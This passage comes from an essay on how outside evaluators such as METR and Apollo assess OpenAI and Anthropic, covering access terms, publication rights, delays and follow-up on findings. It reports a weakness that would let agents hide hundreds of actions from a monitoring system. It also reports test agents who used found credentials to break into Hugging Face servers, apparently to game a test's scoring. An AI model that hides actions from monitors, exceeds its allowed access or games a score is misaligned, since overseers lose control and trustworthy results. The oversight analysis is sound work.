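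Somebody also has to test the software. METR and Redwood each sent a researcher to OpenAI for three weeks in July and August 2026 to look for ways around the system OpenAI had built to catch misbehaving agents. According to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the system. METR announced in March that one of its employees had also found several new weaknesses in Anthropic's systems for catching misbehaving models, during a similar three-week exercise.

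### OpenAI's agreements with outside assessors

OpenAI's November 2026 agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire differ in scope and in how much each assessor can publish. The table gives the main terms, largely as thezvi quotes them in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and includes two earlier arrangements for comparison. Reinforcement learning, which appears in METR's row, is training by trial and reward.

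| Assessor | Scale | What it examines | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Two reports; OpenAI may ask to remove confidential details, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR at OpenAI | One training run at first | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | After OpenAI removes confidential details |
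| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for 2027 | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | A group of researchers | What happens inside models during training | Findings as the work progresses, though mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Risks, incidents and company practices | No veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
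| METR and Redwood, Hugging Face inquiry | Three people for six days | Seven agreed questions about the attack | OpenAI could remove any non-public information |

Some of OpenAI's terms are generous. METR can decide what to look for within the chosen training run, and Apollo can explain how any deletions affect its conclusions. But Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. Apollo may say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. Meta's outside privacy assessor has a stronger position, because the FTC settlement requires it to rely mainly on independent checks rather than on what managers say.

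In September Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", and several safety researchers think the November terms fall far short of it. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objects that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI decides in advance which employees Apollo may speak to. If anyone else approaches Apollo, its assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

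These restrictions matter most when nobody has yet recognised a problem. An assessor who could search internal messages might have connected the server crash in July with the agents' notes that one OpenAI team had seen in May. An assessor who could talk only to approved staff would have had to guess which people to ask for. Worried employees are also less likely to approach an assessor if OpenAI will hear about it.

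Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI in many cases approves each member of the assessment teams. In those cases, the company under review chooses its own checkers, as in Gujarat before the experiment. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.

thezvi also points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Transluce's planned second assessment would come closest, because OpenAI intends to give Transluce information on how test results affect release decisions. Until then, if OpenAI lost the employees who track its commitments, none of the four assessors would be responsible for checking whether it kept them.

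OpenAI replied to NPR that nobody has yet set standards for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list and have a way to get formal statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors would have deep access to the tools and models that matter most for checking its main safety claims.

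The reply is reasonable for a trial, and OpenAI legitimately fears that assessors might take its secrets to competitors. But that fear better justifies restricting what assessors take away than whom they talk to, especially since the company already lets them examine unreleased models. Tomek Korbak, one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, thought embedded audits would work only if auditors had an employee's access, "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job".

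### Anthropic's terms

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company computers and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of Anthropic's models. METR can publish its findings without approval, and if it thinks Anthropic has removed too much, it can object publicly without revealing what was removed.

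Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks. To protect secrets, the team keeps its work from METR's other researchers, even those working with Anthropic on other projects. Restricting the assessors' contact with outsiders addresses the fear of leaks and hinders the assessment less than restricting their contact with employees would.

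Anthropic does not give every assessor these terms. It plans three levels of access, and assessors at the lowest level need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that reviews the chemical and biological part of Anthropic's risk report, is at that level. The assessor for one of the subjects where a missed danger could do the most harm therefore has the weakest right to publish, though Anthropic has said it will consider expanding that right after the review.

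The terms are also voluntary and recent. Earlier the same week, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open. The company could presumably reverse this when the agreement comes up for renewal.

### What the Hugging Face inquiry could examine

The three investigators from METR and Redwood revealed much that the public might not otherwise have learned. About 1,200 agents had used the message board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored so they could trick the scoring, and less to steal the answers.

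OpenAI and the investigators had agreed on seven questions about what the agents did and why. The agreement left out the warnings in May, whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, and how well the company had investigated the attack and planned its response. The public has only OpenAI's account of these matters, which a review function would most need to examine because they concern what people at OpenAI knew and did.

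The investigators also depended on OpenAI to tell them what evidence existed. On their first two visits they had about 285 records, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back and gave them a second set of 1,196 records, which partly overlapped with the first. They thought the larger set greatly improved their report. OpenAI behaved well in supplying it, but if the investigators had not known enough to point out the gaps, they would have based their report on the first set alone.

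METR took no payment from OpenAI, apart from about $400,000 worth of free computing to run the AI reviewers. That avoids the worst of the conflict of interest between auditors and the companies that pay them, but a developer can also reward an assessor with access. Wijk and colleagues wrote that they had worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this had influenced some of their decisions while drafting and negotiating redactions. They stood by their conclusions, but pressures on internal reviewers can evidently affect outsiders too.

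### What outsiders can and cannot do

The clearest advantage of outside assessors is that they can publish. METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic's claims about how much AI was speeding up the company's research set off a public argument about regulation. An employee who released the same findings without permission would probably have lost her job. But an outsider's right to publish depends on the contract. In June 2026, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR (2026), a summary of tests on GPT-5.6 Sol, before publication.

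Assessors can also compare companies. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models. If all four had the same weakness, an employee at one company might think it was normal or not know the others shared it. Outside assessors can also keep their tests secret. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) quotes Google DeepMind researchers on an arrangement in which Google can't see the evaluator's test prompts, so its engineers can't prepare a model for them, even by accident.

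A developer's chief executive can't reorganise an outside assessor such as METR or dismiss its staff, so the assessor should survive changes that would end an internal team, but it may lose its access. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the two organisations that investigated the Hugging Face attack, and when OpenAI dismissed him, they lost the employee there who knew their work best. Agreements that last six weeks or four months also give a developer frequent chances to end the arrangement without dismissing anyone.

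The biggest weakness of outside review is that it is slow. At about 9:40 a.m. on 10 July 2026, an agent in a test found working credentials for Hugging Face. About 19 hours later it could read files on one of the company's servers, and within another 12 hours agents were running their own programs there. An employee with the power to stop the test could have prevented most of this if she had understood an alert on the first day. METR and Redwood reached their agreement with OpenAI on 29 July, 16 days after the attack ended. The Decoder reports that METR has acknowledged a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months.

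Outside assessors can also fail to finish before a planned release. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GPT-5.5 before its launch, and OpenAI then said it had fixed a problem with the safeguards. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), AISI could not properly test whether the final version worked. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that, more generally, outside evaluators often have limited access, information and time. Apollo spent four months at OpenAI, longer than the roughly 110 days between major models, so an assessment of that length could easily begin with one model and end after the next has launched.

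A developer could reduce the delay by giving an embedded assessor the power to hold a release until the board overrules the assessor. An assessor with employee-like access might use that power well but, like an internal auditor, would give up some independence. The announced agreements at OpenAI and Anthropic provide for access and reports, but not the power to hold a release.

### Who acts on the findings

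Much outside review starts from work that employees have already done. For example, Anthropic's staff write the company's risk reports, and METR then examines the evidence and reasoning. In the 2025 pilot, both the report and METR's review went through several revisions, as METR explained. The February 2026 report relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). If Anthropic dismissed the people who produce this evidence, METR would have much less to review. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) likewise describes outside assessments as a way to confirm safety claims or add evidence to them, which requires someone inside the company to make those claims first.

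Somebody also has to make sure that the company fixes what outsiders find. After the three-week test of its monitoring, OpenAI received a 61-page report and later said it had fixed every weakness affecting the safeguards it relies on. METR and Redwood had not verified this when they published their summary. OpenAI may well have fixed them all, but the public is relying on the company's statement, as it is for the final safeguards of GPT-5.5.

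An assessor's finding improves safety only if someone acts on it. If an assessor finds 80% of serious flaws but the company properly fixes only half of the ones found, 60% of the flaws remain. Hiring a better assessor who finds 90% would reduce that to 55%, while fixing 90% of what the first assessor found would reduce it to 28%. A developer that spends its whole review budget on outside assessors could therefore end up less safe than one that keeps a few employees to follow up on findings.

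Much like the programme manager at the invented developer, those employees would record each of the assessors' findings, name the person who has to fix it, set a deadline, and arrange for someone else to test the repair. They would also tell the assessors about changes that are easy to miss from outside, such as a new training method, and recommend holding a launch if a serious flaw was still unresolved as the date approached.

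An internal contact can also slow an awkward inquiry without refusing a request if she receives the findings, chooses which staff the assessor may meet and answers to the head of research. She should therefore report to someone outside research, and assessors should be able to send their findings directly to a board committee. At OpenAI, the obvious recipient is the Safety and Security Committee.

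Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners who work inside large banks, though it admits the parallel isn't perfect. One difference is that regulators, not the banks, send those examiners. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* mentions some critics of private auditors who think only state regulation would avoid the conflicts of interest seen in accounting. The comparison also doesn't support closing a developer's own review team, since a bank with embedded examiners must still keep its own control functions.
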